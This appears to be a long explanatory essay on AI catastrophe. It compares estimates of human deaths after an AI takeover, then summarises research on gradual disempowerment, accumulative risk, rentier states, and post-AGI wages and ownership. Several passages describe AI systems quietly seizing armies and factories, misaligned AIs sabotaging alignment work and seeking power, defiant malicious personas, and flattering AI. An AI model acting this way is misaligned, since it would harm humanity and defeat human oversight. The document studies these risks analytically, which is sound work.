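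|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% | about 30% |
| The struggle for power, if expansion has not killed everyone | no figure | 5% | about 25% |
| Active hostility | 8% | 4% | no figure |

The chances of extinction add up to about 23%, once the 5% applies only to the worlds that survive expansion. Greenblatt rounds the total to 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die on average. The expected share of deaths is therefore

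0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51

or about half.

In the later discussion he became slightly more pessimistic. He raised his estimate of the chance that expansion kills more than half of humanity to perhaps 35%, and put the chance of something effectively like extinction at perhaps 25%, though he said much depends on what counts.

### Nearly everyone or almost nobody

The average would be 50% if everyone died in half of all takeovers and nobody died in the other half, so it does not mean that half of humanity is likely to die. John Clark Levin, who published a response to Greenblatt in 2026, thinks the extremes are much more likely than anything in between.

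Levin argues that people would fight rather than let the oceans boil, and that either they would stop the AI early or it would exterminate them to end the threat. Billions could die as a side effect while the rest lived on only if the AI cared enough to spare the survivors but not enough to mind the other deaths. He adds that hospitals, armies and power grids keep losses low until they fail, after which deaths can rise suddenly.

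He also compares a takeover with airliner accidents. Most accidents kill nobody, but about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, and few kill around a third or a half of the passengers. He admits that the analogy is loose. Other disasters follow a different pattern. The Black Death, for example, killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's people.

The argument about resistance is stronger, but it depends on people still being able to resist when the danger becomes obvious. They might not be able to if an AI had spent years quietly taking control of armies and factories.

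Levin also objects to the whole approach of weighing what an AI would lose by killing or sparing people. When today's AI systems defy people, he says, they have usually slipped into a confused or malicious persona. An AI in that state might kill everyone even if doing so greatly harmed the AI itself, and however little it would have lost by sparing them.

His estimates are:

- a 29% chance that everyone dies, or that a tiny remnant survives in conditions like those of a zoo
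- an 8% chance that a superintelligence kills between 1% and 99% of people
- a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%.

Levin says this comes to about 89% expected deaths if there is a takeover. At first the numbers don't seem to fit. If an average of half the people die in the middle group, deaths across all three groups come to only about 33%. His figure does follow if the 63% consists almost entirely of worlds where no takeover happens. That reading is an inference, since Levin does not show the calculation. The remaining 37% would then be the takeovers, and the expected share of deaths would be

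(29 × 1 + 8 × 0.5) ÷ 37 ≈ 0.89

On this reading, almost nobody dies in most of Levin's futures because the AI never takes over. If it does take over, he thinks it is very unlikely to spare nearly everyone. Greenblatt thinks a takeover that spares nearly everyone is quite possible, and this difference explains most of the gap between their estimates. If 20 of the 63 points were takeovers that killed almost nobody, Levin's figure would fall from 89% to about 58%.

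The philosopher William MacAskill is more hopeful that humanity will survive. In a May 2026 reply to *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* (Hutchinson, 2026), he said that humanity survives in most scenarios where AI disempowers it. When others questioned this, he put the chance that the species would continue past 2100 at more than 50%, and perhaps 80% or more.

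MacAskill estimates that present civilisation needs only one part in ten trillion of the solar system's resources, and that keeping the species alive would take far less. He says humanity would survive if a few AIs had even a small reason to keep some people. Those AIs might feel nostalgia, want to honour promises they made while gaining power, or want humans for scientific experiments, though people kept for experiments would probably not live well.

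His 80% is close to Greenblatt's 75% chance of avoiding extinction, but the two figures measure slightly different things. Disempowerment includes cases where nobody seizes power, and MacAskill expects people to feel "pretty fine" about most of them. Humanity could also survive a takeover that killed seven billion people. Linch, a commenter in the same discussion, agreed with much of what MacAskill said but, like Levin, thought a death toll below 5% or above 95% was more plausible than 35%.

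Historical comparisons avoid some of the guesswork about what an AI would want. Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* draws on what happened to other species when humans arrived, how dangerous earlier inventions were, and how much of the world's resources organisations control. Depending on how he combined the cases, the average chance that superhuman AI causes extinction by 2070 was between 0.03% and 4%, and the average share of humanity's resources that AI would control was between 16% and 26%.

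These figures aren't conditional on a takeover, so they neither confirm nor contradict Greenblatt's 25%. They suggest that losing control is a more common result than dying out. The comparison with other species is more alarming than most of the other comparisons, since on one measure 67% of large animal species died out soon after humans arrived.

### Who should care about the difference

Greenblatt says that someone who raised their estimate of the chance of extinction after a takeover from 10% to 90% probably shouldn't change their actions much. Levin agrees that the question matters little on most worldviews. Both argue that even the survivors would have lost control of the future, which would probably be much worse as a result. Christiano considers the chance of billions of deaths unacceptable whether it is 10%, 50% or 90%.

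This is convincing for someone who cares mainly about the long-run future and thinks little of life under AI rule. Suppose that such a life has a tenth of the value of a free one, and that extinction has none. If a takeover causes extinction 25% of the time, it destroys an average of

0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 ≈ 0.93

of the future's value. If it causes extinction 90% of the time, the loss is 0.99. Preventing a takeover is worth almost the same in both cases. But for someone who thinks that life under AI rule would be nine-tenths as good as a free one, the two losses are about 0.33 and 0.91, and the chance of extinction matters a great deal.

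The average death toll of a takeover also matters to people who care mainly about those alive today. Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, supports faster AI development largely because he expects it to bring billions of living people better medicine and greater prosperity. Suppose someone who shares this concern believes that 1% of humanity would die for each year of delay because cures would arrive later, and is considering a one-year pause that would lower the chance of a takeover by 1.5 percentage points. If a takeover kills half of all people on average, the pause would save 0.75% of humanity, which is less than the 1% who would die from the delay, so they should oppose it. If the average is 89%, as Levin estimates, the pause would save about 1.3%, and they should support it.

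People who work on defences against pandemics have a different reason to care about the number of deaths, because they are trying to lower it. Such defences might not stop a superintelligence from taking power, but Greenblatt notes that they could still reduce the deaths from failed attempts and from the struggle. Hutchinson lists protection against AI-enabled biological weapons among the work that someone worried mainly about extinction would favour.

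The difference also matters for public warnings. In the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, one commenter argued that most people care far more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. If a takeover would probably leave many people alive, warning that everyone will almost certainly die could mislead the public, even if it led them to support the right policies. The commenter compared such a warning to climate activists falsely claiming that a missed emissions target will soon kill everyone.

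Soares rejected the charge, saying that he literally expects people to die and thinks humanity is unlikely to survive in some confined corner of the solar system. He acknowledged that he had not thought about these possibilities in great depth, because he was mostly focused on making the long-run future good.

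## The gradual disempowerment paper

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) examines how people could lose power without anyone seizing it, unlike in the takeover scenarios. The paper is longer and more technical than the 80,000 Hours article of the same title. It assumes that AI improves gradually and that AI systems don't plot to take power. It concludes that ordinary decisions to replace people with AI could still permanently disempower all of humanity, including the owners of the AI systems and the people nominally running governments.

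### Why institutions have served people

Kulveit and colleagues offer two reasons why economies, cultures and states keep giving people a good deal of what they want, without claiming that these systems are just or satisfy everyone. People steer institutions on purpose, by voting, striking, boycotting a company or choosing what to buy. Institutions also need people. A firm needs workers and customers, an army needs soldiers, and a custom dies out if nobody practises it.

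"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that institutions' need for people is easy to underestimate because no society has ever existed without it. States extended schooling and political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and willing soldiers. Even a dictator needs people to staff the security forces, and those people can refuse an order.

Being needed does not guarantee decent treatment. Slave owners needed their slaves' work and treated them terribly. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that human institutions have produced atrocities, including genocide. They claim only that dependence on people limited how badly institutions could treat them, because a system that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed. If AI did the work, a system could fail to meet those needs and still survive.

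### The economy

In the United States, pay for work has made up about 60% of national output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. So people do much of the producing and most of the buying. Most people can buy things only because somebody pays them to work.

Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to others. An accountant with a calculator still had to decide what to calculate. Kulveit and colleagues expect that AI will be able to make that decision too, which could leave few tasks for people to move on to.

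#### Example: a firm that follows its rival

Anna runs a firm that plans deliveries for shops. She charges £100 for a job that costs her £90, including £60 in wages. A rival replaces its planners with AI systems and cuts its price to £70. Anna would rather keep her staff, but at £70 she would lose £20 on every job. She replaces most of them and keeps five people to approve the AI's plans.

Then the rival stops checking its plans and promises a lorry within a minute. Anna's customers still wait an hour for approval, and they begin to leave, so she drops the checks too. Her AI has done what she asked at every step, but no person now makes the firm's daily decisions, and she would lose the firm if she took them back.

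Several things would make Anna's choice harder to refuse. A company can copy an AI system far faster than it can train a planner. Governments regulate and tax human work more heavily than AI. And once people expect machines to take over a job, they stop training for it, so fewer people can do it.

The example alone does not show that humanity loses anything. Anna's customers get cheaper and faster deliveries, competition has always forced firms to copy their rivals, and she still owns the business. The paper's conclusion holds only if the same thing happens in nearly every kind of work, so that the planners cannot find other jobs.

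Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment, relative and absolute. In the relative case, people may be richer than ever, through investments or state benefits, while most economic activity comes to serve purposes unrelated to them. This would be a form of comfortable dependence. In the absolute case, people struggle to meet basic needs in a wealthy economy because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Some things could still be plentiful, such as virtual worlds full of AI characters, or drugs that make it easy to stay in a pleasant state of mind.

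### Culture

Ideas, customs and works of art spread from person to person, some because they help people and others because they exploit human weaknesses. Very harmful ones have tended to disappear, because the communities that adopted them lost out to healthier communities.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could remove this limit. If AI systems write, select and pass on most of what circulates, an idea can survive even if it ruins everyone who believes it. Their early example is Sydney, an emotional and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Models from other companies can now take on the same character after a few lines of prompting. The harm was small, and Sydney spread in large part because people found it fascinating,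 so it is only a partial example of a culture that machines sustain.

A separate worry is that AI could generate and test new forms of persuasion much faster than people learn to resist them. Societies took years to learn to recognise spam and online radicalisation. People would also welcome much of what AI offers, because patience, affection and personal teaching are in short supply.

Human culture would not necessarily decline in the process. Kulveit and colleagues compare its possible future to that of many Indigenous peoples in North America. Their artists have better tools and wider audiences than before, and their communities have stronger ties with each other, but these peoples have little influence on the states they live in.

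### The state

Governments depend on citizens to pay taxes, serve as soldiers and police, and apply the law. If most revenue came from AI companies, a government would have less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them, as already happens in some states that depend on oil revenue. If machines did the policing, the government would need fewer people who might refuse to fire on a crowd, and better surveillance could help it stop protests before they grew. AI systems might also draft and interpret laws too complicated for citizens to follow without AI help.

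Governments would adopt these systems for much the same reasons Anna adopted hers. A state that relied on human officials and soldiers could fall behind its rivals. The early results might be popular, with less crime, less petty corruption and better public services. Elections could continue while politicians relied on AI systems to choose, draft and interpret laws, so the country of the woman born in 2060 could develop without a coup.

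### How the losses reinforce each other

Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one institution to correct another often just moves the problem. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and gives every citizen an income. That prevents poverty, but citizens depend on the government for their living, while the government no longer depends on their taxes. If it also protects them from manipulative AI content, it gains power over what they read. Giving voters more direct control would restrain the government, but it would also expose the government to whatever preferences voters have picked up from AI-made culture.

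Companies can make correction even harder. The tobacco industry spent money for decades to influence laws and public attitudes. Firms that profit from replacing people with AI have a similar incentive, and each success would give them more money to spend on the next campaign.

In principle, the same links could keep people in power. Prosperous voters could elect governments that protect their incomes and their access to honest information, which would help them choose good governments again. Kulveit and colleagues are pessimistic because they expect the incentive to replace people to affect the economy, culture and the state at the same time. They do not measure how strong these effects are, so their argument is a reason to take the danger seriously, but it can't be used to predict how fast the danger would grow.

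### Why loyal AI systems might not be enough

Anna's AI was aligned with her. It followed her instructions and would have handed the decisions back if she had asked, but she didn't ask because taking them back would have ruined her. Kulveit and colleagues conclude more generally that a society can drift away from what people want even while each AI system does what its user asks.

Defenders of the argument offer a simple model. Two groups, each made up of people and AI systems, compete until only the more powerful group survives. The people in one group tell their AI to gain as much power as possible. The people in the other give the same instruction, on the condition that they stay in charge. If that condition slows their AI down at all, the first group wins, and its people may no longer be in charge of anything. David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, similarly told Wiblin in an interview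 that competition could produce a race to the bottom even if everyone had a perfectly aligned personal AI.

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) also supports this view and makes the broader claim that aligned systems can form a harmful collective. Even an aligned collective might produce bad results once it interacts with people, institutions and changing incentives.

Critics reply that staying in charge might require almost no sacrifice. An aligned AI could compete just as hard as its rival and still let its owners decide how to use what it gains. Anna could let her AI plan every delivery while keeping the power to change its goals, sell the firm or switch the system off. The two-group model assumes that competition would eventually take away that power too, and this is the assumption that most needs an argument.

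One argument concerns whom a government's AI would obey. If it obeyed the president personally, a republic would become a dictatorship, so citizens and officials would insist that it serve the state as a whole. But then no individual could simply redirect it, and the people in office might end up approving decisions they had no real power to change.

### Why the authors call it existential

Kulveit and colleagues think it would be an existential catastrophe if humanity lost the ability to direct resources towards human ends, even if nobody died and living standards never fell below today's. Whether they are right depends on how much a comfortable but powerless life is worth.

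*Gradual Disempowerment* also says that humanity's loss of influence could plausibly end in extinction, because people need a lot of land, food and energy, and might be unable to secure them without influence. It gives no probability but quotes the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 saw a 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control of the Earth to AI in a way that led to its extinction. He expected the process to happen mostly between 2030 and 2040. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, also doubted that people would survive for long after handing over control, and he knew of no good solution.

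The claim that the loss would be permanent is harder to support than the claim that it would be serious. People would lose their usual means of correcting mistakes, such as strikes, taxes and effective votes, but they might find others.

### Kasirzadeh's slow collapse

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Kasirzadeh (2024) also rejects the assumption that a catastrophe must be a single sudden event. She distinguishes "decisive" risk, the familiar story of a superintelligence that seizes control, from "accumulative" risk, in which many smaller harms weaken society over time until one further shock causes a collapse it cannot recover from.

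Her illustration is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made reasoned public debate almost impossible, governments watch their citizens constantly, and criminals break into networks through household devices. None of these harms would end civilisation on its own. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash and riots break out. Distrust hampers efforts to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

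Institutions break down in Kasirzadeh's slow disaster, while in the one Kulveit and colleagues describe, they may run better than ever but no longer need people. A country could suffer one disaster without the other, since an efficient AI-run state might handle a blackout well and still leave its citizens unable to overrule it.

Civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh answers that the modern world is far more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed when an outbreak in one region disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread quickly, but most of the disrupted systems recovered, so it does little to show that the damage would be permanent.

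Her scenario does give a reason to connect work on ordinary harms, such as fraud and surveillance, with work on existential risk. She proposes central controls for the most advanced AI, similar to those on nuclear weapons. She also wants a network of bodies to monitor accumulating harms, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system. Each body would watch one sector and share what it finds.

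### Whether AI advisers would raise the alarm

People with excellent AI advisers might see gradual disempowerment coming and stop it. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes by a critic who liked much of the paper, asks how the process could disempower the dozens of people who run the leading states and AI companies. If alignment works, their advisers can tell them truthfully where events are heading. The leaders are few enough to negotiate, and each has a reason to keep an agreement because they deal with each other repeatedly. The critic adds that a slow problem leaves time to study it, and much better AI will be available to help.

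The most common reply is that people often fail to act on good information. Scientists have given governments detailed warnings about climate change, and governments still do too little. Leaders might also accept an arrangement that keeps them powerful for life and leaves AI systems in control afterwards. Even if everyone would gain from cooperating, they might not agree on how to divide the gains.

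The climate comparison fits citizens better than rulers. A president who learns that AI systems will soon make the presidency meaningless has a strong personal reason to act, but an ordinary voter may be powerless to act on the same warning, especially if the government keeps the most capable AI for itself.

The critic also built a stronger version of the scenario, in which people reject the warnings. About 20 companies develop advanced AI, and hundreds more adapt it for customers. Customers prefer systems that flatter them and come to believe that letting AI pursue its own aims is fine. Truthful AI is still on sale, but most people treat its warnings as an attack on their status. The people who remain worried start fewer AI companies and steadily lose influence. The critic found this version more convincing than expected, although it depends on AI systems that are not fully aligned.

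A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Mowshowitz's post argued that a particularly demanding form of corrigibility would solve this kind of problem. A corrigible AI lets people correct it and helps them to do so. Such systems would make it easier to take decisions back, but people would still have to want to, and Anna would still be competing with a rival who didn't.

### Owners, voters and the last people in charge

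Many critics doubt that people would become poor or powerless while they own the machines. Wiblin put to Duvenaud the objection that if people own and operate all the AI systems, the profits go to people. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that even if AI systems could earn and keep money, governments could take more than half of it in tax and give that to humans. People who lost their jobs could vote for this.

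Defenders of the paper answer that ownership and votes protect people only while institutions uphold them. People who lose their savings today can usually find work, but they couldn't if nobody needed their labor. People can also hold legal power without real control. British officials collect taxes in the King's name, for example, but he doesn't decide how to spend them. Critics of this comparison point out that British kings lost their power through war, revolution and an execution, rather than quietly and gradually.

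These replies show how most people could lose their influence, but contain much less about the few who control the most valuable AI systems. The critic therefore concludes that the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either rely on misaligned AI or end in power concentration. Scenarios in which alignment succeeds and everyone still loses power seem coherent to the critic, but perhaps ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

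The critic also doubts that AI could remain slightly misaligned for long. Millions of AI systems would meanwhile be working on alignment, much faster than people can. Fairly well-aligned systems would probably solve the remaining problems, while badly misaligned ones might sabotage the work and seek power, which would be an ordinary takeover. Defenders expect a longer middle period, in which AI systems mostly do what their developers want and companies keep accepting small risks in exchange for better performance.

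The factor of ten is a guess, but the criticism points to a real gap in the paper. Kulveit and colleagues give detailed reasons why a government might stop listening to its citizens, but far fewer why an AI company's owner would lose control of an aligned AI. Even if only the owners kept their power, the paper would still describe an important way for power to become concentrated. Nobody would need to plan a coup, so safeguards against coups would not be enough to prevent it.

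### Resistance and reversal

Jedlička (2026), a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. include feedback that makes the danger worse but leave out feedback that would slow it down. As a result, they describe societies sliding towards disaster without much opposition.

Jedlička draws on many past examples of people who fought back. The Luddites, English textile workers, smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and rural protesters destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, American screenwriters went on strike and demanded protection from AI. Jedlička thinks later movements could be stronger because AI threatens many highly skilled workers, who may be better at organising. He imagines a conflict between people whose livelihoods depend on AI and people who have lost their work or independence to it.

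Jedlička also doubts that disempowerment would spread evenly across the world, because the European Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States, and China's government has tighter control over its companies. He uses the term "social singularity" for a point at which people react so strongly to the expected arrival of superhuman AI that they change how it develops, or prevent it altogether.

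Jedlička's objection that the scenarios contain no braking forces is somewhat too strong. Kulveit and colleagues discuss protest, but expect governments with advanced AI to suppress it. They also propose laws, taxes and new social norms to slow the process, and they expect countries that give up the benefits of AI to lose economic power to those that don't. Jedlička is right that Kulveit and colleagues explore conflict much less than adoption.

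The Luddites are a poor precedent for successful resistance, because the machines stayed. Strikes work when employers need the strikers, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to remove that need. Resistance would probably be most effective early, while firms and governments still depend on the people resisting.

Jedlička concedes that present protests are too small to halt AI and that a failed uprising could strengthen the existing order for decades. He also concedes that events might follow the gradual scenario for a long time before a sudden revolt interrupted it. His critique is a good reason to doubt a smooth and uniform decline, but it does not show that people would win the conflicts he expects.

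### Measuring and slowing the process

Kulveit and colleagues want to find out whether people are losing influence before the loss becomes hard to reverse. They suggest several measurements:

- In the economy, the share of output that comes from AI, the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems mostly make, and the amount of money they spend without supervision.
- In culture, how much widely read or watched material people still create, and how many people form close relationships with AI.
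- In politics, how complicated laws have become, how far officials rely on AI to write and apply them, and whether voting and other democratic methods still change policy.

AI companies are a natural place to measure delegation because they can use their own systems to develop the next ones. If a company announced that its model leads a third of its research projects, up from almost none a year earlier, that would be evidence that delegation is growing quickly, although the company would have decided what counts as leading. We still wouldn't know who chose the projects, whether people could take the work back, or whether the same researchers were just running more projects.

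*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people are often selfish and incompetent, so refusing to hand decisions to a well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake. Kulveit and colleagues accept that a useful measure of disempowerment must distinguish AI that helps people get what they want from AI that displaces their influence, and they list how to do this as an unsolved research question.

To slow humans' loss of influence, "Gradual Disempowerment" suggests laws that require human oversight of critical decisions and limit what AI systems may own. Governments could also tax AI revenues progressively and use the money to support people and keep them involved in important kinds of work. These measures would probably be stopgaps. The more profit a rule prevented, the more firms would gain by evading it. A country that adopted strict rules alone might also fall behind its rivals, so the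 measures would need international agreement.

Other proposals would increase what people can do, through faster and more representative democratic procedures, better forecasting tools, and AI delegates that argue for a person's interests at the speed of other AI systems. Kulveit and colleagues also call for research into how whole societies of people and machines could keep serving people. They say nobody yet has "a concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment.

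Some remedies could work against each other. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) gives the example of AI systems that agree with whatever their users believe. Training them to challenge users could help people hold accurate beliefs, and so make gradual disempowerment less likely. But it would also let AI systems and their developers override some of their users' commitments, which could concentrate power among developers.

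## States and owners that no longer need workers

Some governments already need little of their citizens' work. In Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Libya, oil has at times supplied more than half of the government's revenue, and pumping it takes few workers. Political scientists call these countries rentier states because their governments rely on rent, meaning income from owning something scarce. If institutions treat people well partly because they need those people, as Kulveit and colleagues argue, rentier states should tend to treat people worse than other states do.

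*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) describes several ways oil money could keep an authoritarian government in power. The government can keep taxes low, and people who pay little tax have less reason to demand a say in how the state spends its money. This argument comes from the history of England and France, where people demanded representation when their rulers tried to tax them. The government can also buy support with jobs and subsidies, and it can afford more police and soldiers. Finally, oil can make a country rich without the social changes that tend to lead to democracy elsewhere.

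### Oil and democracy

Ross tested the idea on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He looked at whether countries that relied more on oil exports scored lower on a 0-to-10 democracy scale five years later. He allowed for other likely influences, including the country's earlier score, its average income and the size of its Muslim population. A rise of one standard deviation (a common measure of spread) in oil reliance went with a score 0.49 points lower. For a country as reliant on oil as Kuwait or Nigeria in the 1990s, the estimated loss was 1.5 points.

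Exports of other minerals had a similar effect, but exports of food and other farm products did not. This fits the theory, since farming employs many more people and brings the state much less rent.

The evidence that oil hinders democracy by keeping taxes low is weaker. Countries that raised more of their revenue by taxing people and firms were more democratic, but allowing for this reduced the estimated effect of oil by only 17%. The link between taxes and democracy also faded when Ross tested it with a lag of two or three years instead of one.

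Oil-rich countries might have been undemocratic for reasons unrelated to oil. One way to check is to compare each country with its own past instead of with other countries. Ross reported in a footnote that when he did this, the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Haber and Menaldo used data going back to 1800 and found no general tendency for resource wealth to hold back democracy. They concluded that natural resources had helped democracy or made no difference to it in 45 of 53 countries that relied on them.

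Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and found a break around 1980. In the previous four decades, countries with and without much oil had become democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, those without much oil did so at more than twice the rate of the others. This time the effect remained when they compared each country with its own past. They also objected that Haber and Menaldo had judged the 53 countries without a comparison group. The oil producers had become slightly more democratic, but other countries had democratised much more.

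Andersen and Ross attribute the break to a change in who received the money. Until the 1970s, a few international companies kept most of the profits from oil, and then governments took over the industry. How this evidence applies to AI therefore depends on who would receive the profits. If AI companies keep most of them, the oil states are a better guide to how those companies might behave than to how governments would.

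These studies suggest that oil has helped authoritarian governments survive since about 1980, but they do not show that it destroys established democracies. Ross's model predicts that a new oil field producing $10 billion a year would lower the score of a country of 20 million people by 0.93 points if its average income was $800 a year, but by only 0.16 points if its average income was $8,000. Latin America is an exception. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites research by Thad Dunning in which the region's oil-rich countries were more democratic on average than their peers.

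### The intelligence curse

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine apply the rentier argument to AI in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays. They say that governments and companies look after people because people bring in money, through taxes or profits, and because they can threaten a government's hold on power, by voting or by revolt. Schools, roads and fair courts make workers more productive, so the government gets some of its money back in taxes. A technology company offers its programmers free meals because they could leave for a rival.

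Kulveit and colleagues also argue that a government living on revenue from AI companies would lose its financial reason to educate its citizens. Parents might still prefer human teachers, but Drago and Laine argue that nobody in power would have a reason to fund the schools. They suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Saudi Arabia gets about 75% of its revenue from oil. If OECD countries came to depend on AI companies to a similar degree, the "intelligence curse" that Drago and Laine describe would be under way.

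Drago and Laine expect this curse to be worse than the one that comes with oil. Oil can run out, which gives its owners a reason to build up other industries and train people for them. Oil states also need people to run their ministries and armies, but AI systems and robots might eventually do that work. In *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an earlier essay that became part of the series, the main worry is that a society that depends less on people has less reason to care about them at all, and inequality between people is secondary. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do more or less any work a person can.)

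But some oil states have treated their people well. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea each had resource income of a little over $8,000 per person a year, and both had autocrats who had ruled since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, while the president's circle kept the oil money. Drago and Laine take the comparison from Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who argue that rulers built welfare states like Oman's to keep people quiet when they faced a serious threat of revolt.

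Oman shows that an autocrat can provide for people whose work he hardly needs. Drago and Laine doubt that this would last under advanced AI. A ruler who shares wealth because he fears a revolt can stop once the threat has passed. AI surveillance and cheap armed drones could end that threat by making a revolt hopeless.

Norway is a more encouraging case. When it discovered oil, it had a capable, honest civil service and had been a stable democracy since 1905. Its public oil fund is worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. Drago and Laine consider Norway hard to copy because few countries are so well run. They also cite a study which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those which were already fairly democratic did not. This finding is more encouraging than they suggest, because several of the countries likely to adopt advanced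 AI early are established democracies. But Norway's government gets only about 30% of its revenue from oil and still needs a working population for most of the rest, so Norway's example does not show how a democracy would treat citizens whose work it didn't need.

Since 1982 Alaska has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of that year's dividend during a budget crisis, and the state's supreme court later upheld the veto. Alaskans could vote against him, but receiving the dividend gave them no power to stop the cut.

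### Wages without bargaining power

AI could make workers unimportant without making them poor. The economist Pascual Restrepo shows how in *We Won't be Missed* (2025), which considers an economy in which computers can do every kind of valuable work and the supply of computing power keeps growing.

He distinguishes between bottleneck work and supplementary work. An economy cannot keep growing without more bottleneck work, which probably includes producing energy and delivering goods. It can grow without more supplementary work, such as live performance or hospitality. In his model computers end up doing every kind of bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people. A person's work is then worth only as much as the computing power it saves. In the simplest version, where all work is a bottleneck,

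output = A × (Q + H)

Here Q is the supply of computing power, H is the computing power needed to replace all human workers, and A is how much each unit of computing power produces. Total wages are A × H, so labour's share of output is

H ÷ (Q + H)

Suppose A is 1, H is 60, and Q grows from 40 to 940. Output rises from 100 to 1,000. Total wages stay at 60, but labour's share falls from 60% to 6%. If Q keeps growing, the share approaches zero without anybody taking a pay cut.

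Restrepo also argues that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI. If some workers moved to a zone without advanced AI, they could produce what people produce today and trade with each other. If they had been earning less outside the zone than they could produce inside it, the move would raise total output. But a competitive economy would already be using its workers as productively as possible, so their wages outside can't have been lower.

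This is a good answer to the fear that people shut out of the AI economy would starve, because they could still work for each other. Its weak point is that AI-run firms might outbid them for land and energy, as Kulveit and colleagues warn. Restrepo acknowledges this exception but thinks it is limited, partly because AI would help expand the energy supply. He adds that the combined income from wages, land and other scarce resources would still rise, but a worker who owns no land might not benefit.

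Some workers can also suffer large losses that do not show up in the total. If computing power is plentiful, a firm can automate a task as soon as someone invents a way to. A worker whose last remaining task is automated then takes a sudden pay cut, because no better-paid task is left to move to.

#### Example: an economy ten times as rich

Suppose that land and energy do become scarce. Output rises from 100 to 1,000, but labour's share falls from 60% to 5%. Total wages fall slightly:

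before: 0.60 × 100 = 60

after: 0.05 × 1,000 = 50

The remaining 950 goes to the owners of computers, land and other property. For simplicity, suppose the workers own none of these. Preventing poverty would be very cheap in an economy this rich, because a transfer of 10, about 1% of what the owners receive, would restore the workers' old income.

Now suppose that voters want workers to have 60% of the new output, as they had of the old. The workers' income would be 600, of which 550 would be transfers. They would be ten times as rich as before, and transfers would make up most of their income:

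550 ÷ 600 ≈ 92%

If a later government stopped the transfers, the workers would be left with 50, and going on strike would do them little good. A general strike today would halt most production because machines need people to run them. In the new economy, it would reduce output by about 5%, and the owners would save roughly the same amount in wages. Restrepo's title refers to this loss of importance. He writes that if half of all workers stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but in an AGI world they would not be missed.

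Owners and foreign governments might also be able to withdraw the transfers. Owners who could move their computers abroad could threaten to leave unless the government cut the taxes that fund the transfers. In a country that owned few computers to begin with, people might depend on money from a foreign government that they couldn't vote out.

### Who owns the machines

If most income comes from property, people's incomes depend mainly on what they own, and Trammell and Patel argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that ownership would then become extremely unequal. In the past, they say, accumulating capital (equipment, buildings and other productive property) limited itself. A third hammer is of little use to somebody with two hands, so as the rich bought more equipment, each addition earned them less and workers' wages rose. Robots that can work without people would remove that limit.

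They compare inequality using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and well over 0.9 for shares in public companies. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and 42% owned no shares in 2022. Poorer households hold much of their wealth in low-priced homes, which contribute nothing to production in a robot factory.

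The gap could keep growing because rich people tend to save more and have access to better investments. Many of the fastest-growing firms are private, so ordinary savers can't buy shares in them. Private firms held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and now hold 19%. Poor countries would also lose their main way of catching up with rich ones, bringing in modern equipment for workers who had too little of it.

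Trammell and Patel conclude that only a steep, globally coordinated tax on large fortunes could prevent extreme inequality. One country would struggle to impose it alone. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, and when one raises its tax, the investor puts all new investment in the other. If investments earn 5% a year, the low-tax country will hold twice as much of the investor's capital as the other after about a decade. At 100% a year, this takes about one year.

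#### Whether labour's share would really approach zero

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, replies that labour's share could fall far without approaching zero. For it to reach zero, machines would have to be perfect substitutes for people throughout the economy, or capital would have to accumulate forever. Capital accumulates only while returns are high enough for people to keep saving. Fast progress in AI makes that harder, because last year's chips lose their value and investors want compensation for the loss. He also warns that taxing capital too early would lower workers' wages by leaving them with less equipment to work with.

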